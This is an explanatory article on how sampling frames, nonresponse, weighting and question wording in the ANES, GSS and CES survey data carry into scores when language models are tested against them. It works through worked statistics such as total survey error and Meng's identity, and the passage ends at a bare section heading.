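# Sampling and wording bias in the ANES, GSS and CES when they are used to evaluate language models

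## The three surveys and how they came to be used to judge language models

The American National Election Studies (ANES), the General Social Survey (GSS) and the Cooperative Election Study (CES) are three large academic surveys of the United States public. Political scientists and sociologists built them to study voting and social attitudes and how both change over time. Since about 2023, researchers have also used them to test large language models. In a typical test, the researcher asks a model a survey question and scores its answers against those that people gave, treating the human answers as the ground truth, or correct data.

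However, survey results are estimates that depend on whom the survey office could reach, how it weighted the people who replied, how it worded the question and what it assumed the answers measured. An error in any of these carries over into the model's score, where readers can easily mistake it for a fault or a success of the model.

### The American National Election Studies

The ANES, the oldest of the three surveys, began in 1948 as a pilot at the University of Michigan. Angus Campbell and Robert Kahn's team interviewed 577 people both before and after that year's presidential election. According to ANES, the pilot took a method that earlier researchers had tried in a single Ohio county in 1940 and applied it to the whole country. The Michigan team then covered every presidential and midterm election from 1952 to 1976. In those years, all the money the team raised went into interviewing,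 which left none for checking or improving the questions, and scholars elsewhere had little say in the design.

In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) made the ANES a national resource and asked it both to keep repeating its core questions, so that researchers could follow trends, and to improve how those questions measure political attitudes. ANES acknowledges that these duties conflict, because replacing a question with a better one interrupts the time series. Some ANES wordings therefore remain in use for the sake of continuity, which matters when a model's score depends on them.

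Scholars at Michigan and Stanford now lead the ANES, with associates at Duke and the University of Texas at Austin, according to the University of Michigan's page *The American National Election Studies (ANES)*. Its main product is the Time Series Study, which interviews the same people before and after a presidential election. The questions cover social background, party loyalty, values, views of candidates and social groups, policy opinions and political participation. In ANES's *2024 Time Series Study*, the first interviews ran from August 3 to Election Day and the second from November 7 to the following February. People answered face to face, by phone, by video, on the web or on paper. Nearly a fifth of the questions were new that year.

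Anyone can download the ANES data as a file in which each row is one anonymous respondent and each column holds the answers to one question. A codebook gives the question wordings, and a separate file has information on whether respondents actually voted. ANES also revises the main file after release. It issued one version of the 2024 data in August 2025 and another in May 2026, so two teams that both test a model on "ANES 2024" may have used different data.

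### The General Social Survey

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, runs the GSS. In 1971, its director, the sociologist James A. Davis, proposed a yearly national survey whose data would go to every interested scholar immediately and for free. Until then, according to NORC's *50 Years of the General Social Survey*, well-connected researchers raised the money for large surveys and released the data only after they had finished with them. Davis told the University of Chicago Magazine that his idea was "sort of a primitive socialism." The social indicators movement of the 1960s also helped motivate the survey. Its supporters wanted measures of how people felt about their lives alongside the government's economic statistics.

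The NSF and the Russell Sage Foundation funded the first General Social Survey (GSS) in 1972. Its topics included social class, the family, race relations, civil liberties and morale. A major objective was to repeat questions from earlier national surveys (Davis 1992, *General Social Survey, 1972*), so some GSS wordings are older than the GSS. NORC ran the survey almost every year until 1994 and has run it every second year since, apart from a pandemic round in 2021.

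The average GSS interview lasts 90 minutes. Part of it is a "replicating core" of questions repeated from round to round, on subjects such as gun control, gender roles and confidence in institutions. The rest consists of modules that cover one topic in depth, including a set also used in dozens of other countries. NORC asks many core questions of only a random two-thirds of the sample, rotating them across three overlapping "ballots" to fit more questions in. Anyone using the data to build a test for a language model will therefore find many answers missing because respondents were not asked the question, rather than because they refused to answer.

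The GSS's individual records are also free, and NORC's cumulative file for 1972 to 2024 holds 75,699 of them. NORC warns users to check the codebook for the exact wording of questions, because the short labels in the data are only a general guide to what interviewers asked. The warning also applies to anyone who uses a program to turn survey files into prompts, since a label like "Abortion if woman wants for any reason" is not the wording respondents heard.

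### The Cooperative Election Study

The Cooperative Election Study (CES) is newer than the other two surveys. It began in 2006 as the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, when a consortium of 39 universities pooled its money to build a larger sample. A national sample of one or two thousand people includes very few from any one state and even fewer from any one congressional district. Each participating team buys a survey of 1,000 people. Half of the questionnaire is the team's own, and the other half, the Common Content, is the same for every team, so the teams' samples can be combined into one very large sample. The price for the 2025 round was $14,000 per team. National samples have exceeded 50,000 people in every recent federal election.

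Political scientists at Tufts, Brigham Young and Harvard coordinate the CES with the polling company YouGov, which conducts the survey online. In even years respondents answer once before the election and once after it; in odd years they answer only once, in November. The Common Content, which all respondents are asked, covers vote choice, general political attitudes, political knowledge and opinions on bills that Congress has voted on. The project releases these answers as individual records, with each respondent's registration and turnout checked against official voter files. Each participating research team also asks its own questions and keeps those answers private for a time.

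Respondents to the Cooperative Election Study come from YouGov's opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys and have unknown chances of selection. YouGov uses sample matching to make the respondents resemble the country. The study's *About & Methodology* page explains that YouGov draws a random list of people from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. For each person on the list, it then picks the available panel member most similar in age, race, gender, education and voter registration.

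### Survey terms and the ways a survey can err

The ANES and GSS start from a different kind of sample than the CES. They also differ from each other in their target population, the set of people a survey is supposed to describe. The ANES targets eligible voters. The GSS targets adults who live in households and can answer in English or, since 2006, in Spanish. It excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. A tester who scores a model against the GSS and then writes about "Americans" is therefore making a claim about people the survey doesn't cover.

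The sampling frame is the list or procedure from which researchers select people, for example a file of postal addresses. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A weight is a number that determines how much one respondent counts. If young men make up a tenth of the population but only a twentieth of the respondents, each young man can count double. The mode is the way people answer, such as on the web or face to face. An item is one question together with its answer options.

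A 1936 poll described in Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* shows why such distinctions matter. The magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. Alf Landon had a clear lead in the returned ballots, but President Franklin Roosevelt won the election in a landslide. Telephones and cars were still expensive, so the sampling frame overrepresented richer people, who tended to favor Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot.

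Survey researchers classify such failures with a scheme called total survey error. *When survey science met web tracking* (Bosch and Revilla, 2022) summarizes the version by Robert Groves and colleagues. In that version, errors of representation concern who ends up in the data, and errors of measurement concern what their answers mean. The first four rows below are errors of representation and the last three are of measurement. The examples are invented, except for the two cases from 1936.

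| Error | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The frame misses part of the target population | The *Digest*'s lists left out voters who had neither a telephone nor a car |
| Sampling | Chance decides whom a random draw picks | A draw of 1,500 adults happens to contain too many Texans |
| Nonresponse | People who take part differ from people who do not | Landon's supporters returned their ballots more often |
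| Adjustment | Weights correct for the wrong traits, or for too few | Weights fix the balance of ages but leave too many people who follow politics |
| Validity | The item captures something other than the intended concept | A question on churchgoing stands in for strength of belief |
| Measurement | A person's reply departs from the true answer | Someone who stayed home tells the interviewer that they voted |
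| Processing | Staff change an answer's meaning after the interview | A coder files a written remark about Medicare under "taxes" |

Each of these can produce bias, variance or both. Salganik's chapter on *The total survey error framework* asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 results and the true value, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. The usual summary adds them up:

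mean squared error = bias² + variance

A survey that is on average 2 percentage points too high, with a standard deviation of 1 point, has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. An unbiased survey with a standard deviation of 3 points has a mean squared error of 9, so the biased survey is closer to the truth on average. Adding respondents reduces the variance but not necessarily the bias, which is how the 2.4 million ballots in the Literary Digest's 1936 poll produced a precise but wrong forecast. The published margin of error typically covers only sampling error. A model whose results fall within that margin has matched the survey about as closely as a repeat of the survey might, and it has also matched any bias in the survey.

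Errors of measurement are harder to see, because there is no record of people's true attitudes to check their answers against. One way to detect them is a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Because the split is random, a difference between the halves larger than chance would produce comes from the wording or layout. (GSS "ballots" are different and determine which items a person is asked at all.) NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that NORC used experiments of this kind in 2022 and 2024 to test whether showing web respondents several questions together in a grid changes their answers. Comparisons between groups also require measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude answer an item alike, whatever group they belong to.

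### How a language model answers a survey question

A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, set out the standard way to get a survey answer from this. The tester types the question, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends with the word "Answer:". The tester then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the letters, ignores everything else the model might have written, and rescales the letters to add up to one:

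share of option *i* = P(letter *i*) ÷ sum of P over all the option letters

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, with the other 0.50 spread over all other continuations. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 60, 30 and 10 percent. Testers compare these figures with poll results, but the figures describe one model's uncertainty about its next word, which isn't obviously the same sort of thing as disagreement among people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order and lettering of the options can shift the percentages on their own. Some companies reveal few or none of their models' probabilities, so testers must fill in the missing ones or ask the same question many times and count the replies.

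When asked this way, the model answers as itself, or at least as nobody in particular. A persona prompt instead describes a person, such as a 58-year-old white woman in rural Ohio who finished high school and usually votes Republican, and asks the model to answer as that person would. The result is a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is often called a silicon sample. Testers commonly copy the descriptions from real survey records, so each synthetic respondent has a human counterpart whose answers are known. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, did this for 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey.

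### Three uses of the same data

Researchers use survey data with language models for at least three purposes, and for each, they treat the survey as the truth about something different. The GSS question on whether people favor or oppose a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun can illustrate all three.

Some researchers want to know whether synthetic respondents can stand in for people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the idea prominent in 2023 with silicon samples modeled on ANES respondents. This work treats the survey as the truth about how people of a given description answered. The tester gives the model the Ohio woman's traits and checks whether it answers the gun item as she did, or as people like her did. *ElectionSim* (2024) applies the approach to voting, with a benchmark for simulated presidential elections that draws on the ANES 2020 records. Researchers hope to save money,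 since interviews are expensive. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a model's value as a number of human respondents.

A model can do well at predicting the average answer of people like a respondent but badly at predicting her own answer. In Suchecki and Florès's test, the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who shared a persona's traits, but at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the actual person behind the persona. Suchecki and Florès acknowledge that even the person's own answer is an unreliable standard, because it is one noisy observation of her attitude and she might have replied differently on another day. Official results and voter files provide some outside check on reported votes, but the main check on an opinion about gun permits is another survey.

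Other researchers ask whose opinions a model expresses when it isn't given a persona. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this for American demographic groups in 2023, and Esin Durmus and colleagues did it across countries. They treat the survey as the true distribution of opinion in a population and its subgroups. If a model splits 80 to 20 in favor of gun permits, the tester looks for the groups whose split is closest. A close match shows that the model's answers resemble a group's, but it doesn't show whether permits are a good idea. A model that resembles no group hasn't made a factual error, as it would have if it got a date wrong.

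A third line of work measures political lean. Fabio Motoki, Shangbin Feng and their respective colleagues had models fill in whole "political compass" questionnaires, which convert a set of answers into a position on a scale. Such a scale needs a midpoint and a key that classifies answers as left or right. A national survey can supply both if the tester looks up how Democrats and Republicans answered and places the model somewhere between them. The tester then treats the survey as the truth about where the political sides and the center lie, which is a stronger assumption than the other uses require. The GSS can show how self-described Republicans answer the gun item, but its data don't establish that the average answer is neutral.

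The same survey error can cause different problems in each case. Suppose people who follow politics closely are overrepresented among the respondents and hold firmer views than others. The split for the whole population will be wrong, and so will any midpoint the tester derives from it. A comparison of synthetic respondents with their human counterparts may be less affected, provided the persona includes interest in politics.

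### Why these surveys

Researchers use these surveys in large part because they are convenient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that well-known surveys give machine learning researchers carefully written questions along with human answers, and that both are already public. Persona prompts require the individual records, because published percentages show how many women or how many Ohioans favor gun permits but don't link one person's age, state, education and party to that person's answer. The drawback of public data is that codebooks and published results are on the web, where developers gather training text, so a model may have been trained on the answers before the test.

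The ANES and GSS also appeal to testers because they go back to 1948 and 1972 respectively. A tester can use them to check whether a model tracks changes in opinion or only reflects opinion at one date. The CES has a shorter history but enough respondents to compare states and small groups.

Reputation is another part of the surveys' appeal. Social Science Space, a news site for the field, counts the ANES and GSS among three "gold" surveys that the NSF supports, and NORC knows of more than 32,500 publications and theses that use GSS data. Scholars value the surveys for describing the American public and how it changes. That is a good reason to prefer them to a casual online poll, but it doesn't show that a given item, written decades ago for another purpose, is suitable for evaluating a language model.

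The supply of new survey data is no longer secure. In April 2026, the American Political Science Association protested against a plan to close the NSF directorate that supports the ANES and the GSS (APSA, 2026). In August, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) reported that the NSF's budget contained no money for the directorate. If survey rounds shrink or stop, testers will be scoring new models against increasingly old answers.

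Much of the best-known research on models and public opinion uses surveys other than the ANES, GSS and CES. Santurkar and colleagues took their questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Durmus and colleagues combined Pew's international polls with the World Values Survey, which covers several dozen countries. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as income and health insurance and has almost no opinion questions. Methods transfer easily between these datasets, but results transfer much less easily because each dataset has its own sampling frame, question wording and survey modes.

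## Who is counted: sampling frames, nonresponse, matching and weights

The three surveys have different target populations, and each misses part of its own. Survey offices try to correct for this with weights, and the CES team also selects respondents who resemble the people on a target list. These corrections differ enough that a language model's close match with "the public" means something different for each survey.

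### Target populations and who is missing from them

For the 2024 study, ANES (2025) defined eligible voters as U.S. citizens aged 18 or older who live outside institutions and other group quarters, and put their number at 234.1 million. They need not have registered or voted. The GSS and the CES target adults in general, including non-citizens. The country has roughly 260 million adults, so the ANES leaves out about a tenth, mostly non-citizens.

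| | ANES 2024 | GSS 2024 | CES 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adult citizens in households | Adults in households | Adults |
| Where respondents come from | Residential postal addresses, plus a panel begun in 2016 | NORC's national frame of households | YouGov's opt-in panel, online advertisements and another survey provider |
| Who has no chance of selection | Non-citizens; people in institutions or group quarters; people without a postal address; people who speak neither English nor Spanish | People in institutions or group quarters; people without a home; people who speak neither English nor Spanish | People who do not go online, or who never sign up or click |

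Before the GSS added Spanish in 2006, it interviewed people only in English. According to the GSS sampling appendix, this rule excluded about 2 percent of adults in households from 1983 to 1987, and 60 to 65 percent of those excluded spoke Spanish. The GSS also excludes people who live outside households, which affects the young and the old most. In 1980, 9.4 percent of people aged 18 to 24 lived outside households, mostly in college dormitories and military quarters, as did 11.4 percent of people aged 75 and older, mostly in nursing homes. Only about 1 percent of people between 25 and 64 did. These figures are old, but the rule still applies. People who live at home but are too ill to answer remain in the target population, so they count as nonrespondents.

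Address lists also have gaps. DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study*, describe "drop points," buildings where several homes share one mailbox and the address doesn't tell them apart. The 2020 study kept drop points with two to four homes and left out larger ones, because staff could not reliably pick one home at random. Drop points of all sizes made up 2.9 percent of residential addresses nationwide, but their share of homes was far higher in some cities, at roughly a fifth in New York, 15 percent in Chicago and a tenth in Boston. People who live at drop points tend to have lower incomes and more often belong to minority groups.

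How much such a gap matters depends on its size and on how different the missing people are:

coverage bias = share of the target population missing × (average answer of the people covered − average answer of the people missing)

Suppose 70 percent of the people on the list favor gun permits, and 90 percent of the people missing from it do. If 3 percent of the population is missing, the survey result is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points too low. In a city where 20 percent are missing, it is 4 points too low. A national percentage can therefore be nearly right while the percentages for poor city residents are several points off. Testers who build persona prompts often score models on groups of about that size.

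The same formula gives the gap between two target populations. If non-citizens differ from citizens by 30 points on an immigration item, a perfect survey of adult citizens and a perfect survey of all adults will differ by about 3 points. A model cannot match both exactly, even though each is correct for its own population.

### The ANES sample in 2024

ANES completed 5,521 interviews before the 2024 election. It reports that 1,042 came from a new sample recruited for in-person interviews, 2,308 from a new web sample and 2,171 from a panel of people who had taken part since 2016. ANES also interviewed 987 people who had just answered the GSS, and it releases the data from those interviews separately.

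For the in-person sample, staff sorted metropolitan areas, counties and groups of counties by Republican vote share and turnout in 2020, then drew 60 of them. The counties that contain Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston and Phoenix were certain to be included. Staff drew four small areas within each of the 60, then drew households in those areas from the Postal Service's address file. They also used voter files to estimate how likely the people at each address were to have voted for Trump in 2020, and sorted the addresses by that estimate. An interviewer then picked one adult citizen in each household at random. For the web sample, staff selected 6,800 addresses from an initial 40,000. Sorting by past votes ensures that Republican and Democratic places enter the sample in roughly the right proportions, but the people at a selected address can still decline to take part.

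The ANES response rate was 33 percent for the in-person sample and 36 percent for the web sample, even though ANES put $5 or $10 in cash in the first letter and eventually offered reluctant people $100 or more. Nonresponse bias follows the same formula as coverage bias, with nonrespondents in place of people missing from the frame. If 64 percent do not respond and they differ from respondents by 5 points on an item, the unweighted result is off by 3.2 points. If they don't differ, the result is right at any response rate, but nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have answered.

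The 82 percent rate that ANES reports for the panel is the share of people interviewed again in 2024 among those who had completed both the 2016 and 2020 studies, so it is not comparable to the response rate for a new sample. DeBell and colleagues count 3,646 people who finished the 2016 study, and the 2,171 interviewed in 2024 are about 60 percent of them. Both rates leave out people who refused in 2016. The panel, which supplies 39 percent of the pre-election interviews, also excludes anyone who turned 18 or became a citizen after the 2016 election.

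Some ANES items appear only in the second interview, after the election. *Module 6 (2021-2026) Codebook Part 5* (2025), from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a project that pools national election studies, reports that about 90 percent of ANES respondents answered again, and 85 percent in the new web sample. Combined with the original 36 percent response rate, that 85 percent gives an overall rate of about 31 percent, so a post-election item is answered by a somewhat more willing group than a pre-election item in the same file.

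### What the ANES weights adjust

ANES corrects for these losses by raking. Staff scale the weights so that the sample matches known population totals for one trait, such as age by gender. They then do the same for the next trait, which slightly upsets the match on the first, so they repeat the cycle until the sample matches on every trait. The 2024 traits include age, gender, marital status, race, education, region, birthplace, home ownership, population density, income and whether the person voted early.

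The list does not include which candidate people voted for. In February 2025, ANES was still considering whether to fit the 2024 weights to electoral results. CSES uses the term "political weight" only for a weight that makes respondents' reported votes match the official count. In December 2025, it listed none for the United States.

In the 2020 study, DeBell and colleagues saw bias in the vote choices that respondents reported, so they tried weighting on additional traits to reduce it. They kept density, income and early voting. They dropped a measure of each county's election outcome and two measures based on split-ticket voting, because none of them helped. They used past vote choice only for the panel, which they weighted to match totals from ANES's own 2016 survey. The ANES vote shares for 2020 are therefore close to an independent test of the sample. The turnout figures are less independent,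 because the early-voting trait also separates voters from non-voters.

Weights have a cost in precision. With unequal weights, a few people count for a lot, and the results scatter more widely. The usual measure of this is the design effect:

design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. For the 2020 ANES pre-election interviews, the average design effect was 1.85, so the 8,280 respondents carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 4,476. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could be expected to get, and a tester who computes it from the raw number of respondents will set it too high.

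### The GSS sample in 2024

*GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) reports that NORC selected 13,900 cases for the 2024 GSS and completed 3,309 interviews. That is 23.8 percent of the cases, but the official response rate is 44.6 percent. The official rate is weighted and excludes the estimated number of unresolved cases that were ineligible. The ANES formula counts every unresolved case as a refusal, so the GSS rate of 44.6 percent and the ANES rate of 36 percent are further apart than they would be under the same formula.

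NORC added 677 Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents from AmeriSpeak, a panel it recruits by random selection from the same frame as the GSS. By the standard calculation, 19.5 percent of the 3,419 panel members NORC invited responded. However, most households that NORC had approached to join AmeriSpeak never joined or had since left. When Wells and colleagues count those losses, the response rate falls to 3.5 percent. The rate for the combined sample is 37.7 percent.

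The respondents added from the panel differ from main-sample respondents of the same race or ethnicity. Among Black respondents, 17.3 percent of panel members and 10.3 percent of the main sample were aged 18 to 25, while 6.7 percent of panel members and 13.9 percent of the main sample had not finished high school. Among Hispanic respondents, 30.2 percent of panel members and 42.8 percent of the main sample were born abroad. Some opinions also differed, which Wells and colleagues attribute partly to panel members answering only on the web.

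National results change little when the panel members are included. In a comparison of 144 questions, 91 percent of the differences were within one percentage point. Results for Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents changed more, with over 10 percent of the differences exceeding 6 points in either direction. The main sample had 185 people in that group, and adding the panel raised the number to 405. The extra cases are in the 2024 single-year file but not in the cumulative file that begins in 1972, so a model's score on this group depends partly on which file the tester uses.

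NORC weights the GSS on age, sex, race, Hispanic origin, education, marital status, region and whether the person was born in the United States, but not on any political trait. If Democrats are more likely to respond than Republicans of the same age, race and education, the weights will not correct the resulting imbalance.

The GSS was not a full probability sample in its early years, which matters to testers who use it for its long history. From 1972 to 1974, NORC drew city blocks at random, but interviewers filled quotas for sex, age and employment on each block. They had to call after three in the afternoon or on weekends and holidays to find people who worked. Half of the 1975 and 1976 samples used the same method, and NORC has selected individual respondents at random since 1977.

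### How YouGov matches and weights the CES

Schaffner and Kuriwaki, in *Cooperative Election Study FAQs*, describe the CES as representative of all American adults. A large share of its respondents are YouGov panel members, who earn points for each survey and exchange them for gift cards. Others arrive through online advertisements or from another survey company. YouGov turns these volunteers into the published sample in five steps:

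1. It draws the target list from the American Community Survey, using the 2023 edition for the 2024 study. The people on the list never take part.
2. It matches each person on the list to the available respondent at the smallest weighted distance over registration status, age, race, gender and education.
3. It drops the respondents it did not need. More people complete the questionnaire than appear in the data.
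4. It applies entropy balancing, a method that looks for the most even set of weights under which the sample reproduces the census figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic origin and education, including combinations such as education within each race.
5. It adjusts the weights again to match totals for other traits, among them voter registration, vote choice and whether people call themselves born-again Christians, and then cuts back the largest weights.

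The distance in the second step works like distance on a map, with traits in place of directions:

distance² = sum over traits of [importance of the trait × (value for the person on the list − value for the respondent)²]

If the list contains a registered 34-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree, a 36-year-old respondent who is otherwise the same on these traits is a close match, while a 34-year-old man without a degree is a poor one. In a large panel, most people on the list will have a close match on these five traits. But the matching does not account for anything else, including how much someone follows politics or enjoys answering surveys, both of which plausibly affect who joins a panel.

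The published file contains more than one weight. Since 2018, one has covered all adults and another only active registered voters, so choosing the wrong column changes the target population without warning. Schaffner and Kuriwaki say that the sample design accounts for states but not congressional districts. Estimating district opinion therefore requires extra modeling, even though the file records each respondent's district.

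### Why the CES agrees with election results

The fifth step weights the CES sample to match the official election result, so agreement between the two is little evidence of the panel's quality. Suppose a matched sample contains 1,000 voters, of whom 440 say they voted for Trump and 560 for Harris, and the official result was an even split. The adjustment gives each Trump voter a weight of 500 ÷ 440, or 1.14, and each Harris voter a weight of 500 ÷ 560, or 0.89. The weighted sample then splits evenly, as it would have whatever the original numbers were.

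In the Cooperative Election Study's *CES estimates on the 2024 presidential election*, published before the vote, Harris led Trump among likely voters by 51 to 47 percent. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so the estimate of the lead was off by about 5.5 points. The error is much smaller in the weighted final data because the weights now use the election result. Chooi (2026) makes the same point in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* and therefore tests the CES without its weights.

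Weights calculated after an election can mislead someone who tests a language model. Suppose a researcher creates synthetic respondents from CES records, asks the model how each would vote, and adds up the answers using the CES weights. If the total is close to the official result, that is partly because of the weights, which the CES team calculated after the votes were in. A fairer test would use weights from before the election.

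The adjustment is still useful for studying opinion because votes and opinions are correlated. If 50 percent of the Trump voters and 90 percent of the Harris voters in the invented sample favor gun permits, support is 72.4 percent before the adjustment and 70 percent after it. But the adjustment corrects only the share of Trump voters. If Trump voters who avoid survey panels favor permits less, and support among all Trump voters is actually 40 percent, then overall support is 65 percent. The weighted estimate is still 5 points too high, and researchers could not detect the error from the vote totals.

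### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error that remains when a sample is not random:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly being in the sample is related to a person's answer. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any unweighted sample average.

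The size of the CES makes a good example. It has 60,000 respondents from about 260 million adults, so f is 0.00023 and the square root is about 66. For a yes/no item on which the population splits evenly, σ is 0.5. Suppose ρ is only 0.001:

error = 0.001 × 66 × 0.5 = 0.033, or about 3.3 percentage points

A random sample of 60,000 would have a standard error of 0.2 points. An error of 3.3 points is what one would typically expect from a random sample of about 231 people. The figure of 231 comes from a second formula:

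effective sample size ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The effective sample size that survey offices calculate from their weights reflects only the extra variance that weighting causes, while Meng's also accounts for bias.

A correlation as small as 0.001 between people's answers and their inclusion in the sample arises if those who would say "yes" are about 14 percent more likely to be included than those who would say "no." Under random sampling from a population of 260 million, the correlation is typically about 0.00006, and it shrinks as the population grows. A fixed correlation therefore adds more error, relative to random sampling, in a large population than in a small one, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

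The conventional margin of error for 60,000 people is about 0.4 points either way, so a tester might treat a 2-point gap between a model and the CES as a clear failure of the model. But with a correlation of 0.001, error in the survey could easily explain the gap.

### Applying the identity to the 2024 CES

The correlation, ρ, is normally unknown because calculating it requires the true answer, which is available for elections. Chooi compared the matched but unweighted 2024 CES sample with the official result in each state and solved for ρ.

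For Trump, the average correlation was −0.0044 when Chooi used all respondents and −0.0030 after correcting for turnout. Meng found −0.0045 for 2016. A negative value means the sample contains too few Trump voters. For Harris, the correlation was close to zero among all respondents and slightly positive, at 0.0013, after the turnout correction. In the raw data, the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote was 13 points. Restricting the sample to people whose vote the CES confirmed in official files lowered the error only to 12 points.

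Chooi then converted the errors into effective sample sizes:

| State | Respondents | Effective sample size for Trump's share |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 |
| California | 4,035 | 13 |
| Pennsylvania | 2,503 | 18 |
| Alaska | 117 | 18 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 17 |

The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. By this measure, Texas's estimate was hardly better than Wyoming's, despite thousands more respondents. The conventional margins of error still shrank as samples grew, and in the largest states the official result was more than ten standard errors from the estimate.

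These numbers make the CES look less accurate than it generally is. They describe one item, without the weights that the CES team provides, and they include respondents who did not vote. Among confirmed voters, the error no longer grew with state population at the rate that Meng's law predicts. The calculation also cannot separate selection from measurement as reasons the answers differ from the election result. A Trump voter who never joined the panel (selection) has the same effect on ρ as one who joined but named another candidate (measurement).

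Chooi's proposed correction uses only information available before the election. It takes the average correlation from 2016, scales it with the identity, using 2016 turnout rates, and subtracts the resulting error from the 2024 estimate. The typical error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5, while the CES's own weights, which use the 2024 outcome, brought it to 9. An error of 5 points is still too large to call a close state. This is also a single test, and the correction worked because the bias in 2024 was similar to the bias in 2016. Chooi warns that the similarity may not last, especially if the CES changes how it samples.

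The correction cannot be applied to most of the items researchers use to score language models, because it requires a past case in which the true value became known. There is no official count, for example, of how many adults favor gun permits. The correlation for a vote is at best weak evidence of the correlation for a related opinion.

### The case for matched samples

The ANES and GSS can also be biased. They select people at random, but two-thirds of those selected for the new ANES samples did not respond, so the ANES has to assume that nonrespondents resemble respondents of the same age, race, education and so on. YouGov makes the same kind of assumption about people who never joined its panel. The CES relies on this assumption more heavily because nobody knows the chance that a given adult will join the panel, whereas in the ANES everyone's chance of selection is known and only their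 chance of responding is uncertain. Still, random selection did not prevent the vote-choice bias in the 2020 ANES.

Other polls also overestimated Harris's margin in 2024. Chooi cites an average of 25 polls that had her ahead by 1.6 points, about 3 points too high. The CES error was larger, but the shared direction suggests that Trump voters' reluctance to answer, or to answer candidly, was not limited to one panel.

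Older evidence also favors opt-in samples. In *Does Survey Mode Still Matter?* (2014), Stephen Ansolabehere and Brian Schaffner ran nearly the same questionnaire in 2010 on an opt-in internet panel, by telephone and by mail, and checked the answers against government records where they could. They found that a carefully run opt-in panel was about as accurate as the telephone survey. Both have helped run the CES, so they had an interest in the result, and the test dates from a time when telephone surveys were still a strong competitor. Still, it shows that an opt-in sample need not be worse than the realistic alternative, a random sample with many refusals.

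The other argument for using the CES is its size. The 2024 CES includes over 36,000 people with a confirmed vote and more than 23,000 non-voters, according to the Cooperative Election Study's *Trump built his support in 2024 by taking advantage of cracks*. The main sample of the 2024 GSS has 3,309 people, too few to test whether a model can tell young Black men in the South from young Black men in the Midwest. The CES may have enough, and a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out when calculating the difference between them. The CES is therefore a better standard for such comparisons than for the exact percentage of the public that holds a view.

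### How misreporting can swamp a small group

Researchers are also tempted to use large samples to study very small groups, where a different error becomes the main problem. The best-known example is a 2014 study by Jesse Richman, Gulshan Chattha and David Earnest, who used the CES to estimate how many non-citizens vote in American elections, which is illegal in federal contests. They found 339 self-described non-citizens among 32,800 respondents in 2008 and 489 among 55,400 in 2010. Some said they had voted or were listed in voter files as having voted. Their best estimate was that 6.4 percent of non-citizens voted in 2008 and 2.2 percent in 2010, and they argued that these votes could have decided close races.

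Ansolabehere, Samantha Luks and Schaffner replied in 2015 that the supposed non-citizen voters were probably citizens who had ticked the wrong box. They checked this using about 19,000 CES respondents who were interviewed in both 2010 and 2012. Of these, 20 said they were citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012. Hardly anyone gives up citizenship, so almost all of these answers must be mistakes in one of the two years. This error rate, about 0.1 percent, would be very low for almost any survey question.

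But citizens outnumber non-citizens in the CES by about a hundred to one. At that error rate, around 32 citizens in the 2008 sample would have described themselves as non-citizens. If 70 percent of them voted, they would account for about 23 voters in a group of 339. Even if no actual non-citizens voted, the group's apparent turnout would be 6.7 percent, slightly above the estimate of 6.4 percent.

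Ansolabehere and colleagues then looked at the 85 people who said they were non-citizens in both years, since hardly anyone makes the same mistake twice. They concluded that the likely rate of non-citizen voting was zero. Richman and colleagues later responded that mistaken answers could not explain all of their cases. With a group of only 85, a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent would remain plausible even if none of them voted. Voter files add some uncertainty too, since Schaffner and Kuriwaki acknowledge that a few respondents get matched to someone else's record. But Ansolabehere and colleagues are still right that errors of 0.1 percent are enough to produce the original finding, so it is not good evidence that non-citizens vote.

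The same arithmetic applies when a tester scores a model on a small group. If a group makes up 1 percent of a survey and 0.1 percent of everyone else is placed in it by mistake, about 9 percent of its apparent members are misclassified. A model that describes the real group accurately will lose points for not matching those respondents. Non-citizens are an especially poor choice in the CES because they were only about 1 percent of its respondents in 2008 and 2010, far below their share of the adults it aims to describe.

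## What is asked: wording, answer options and mode

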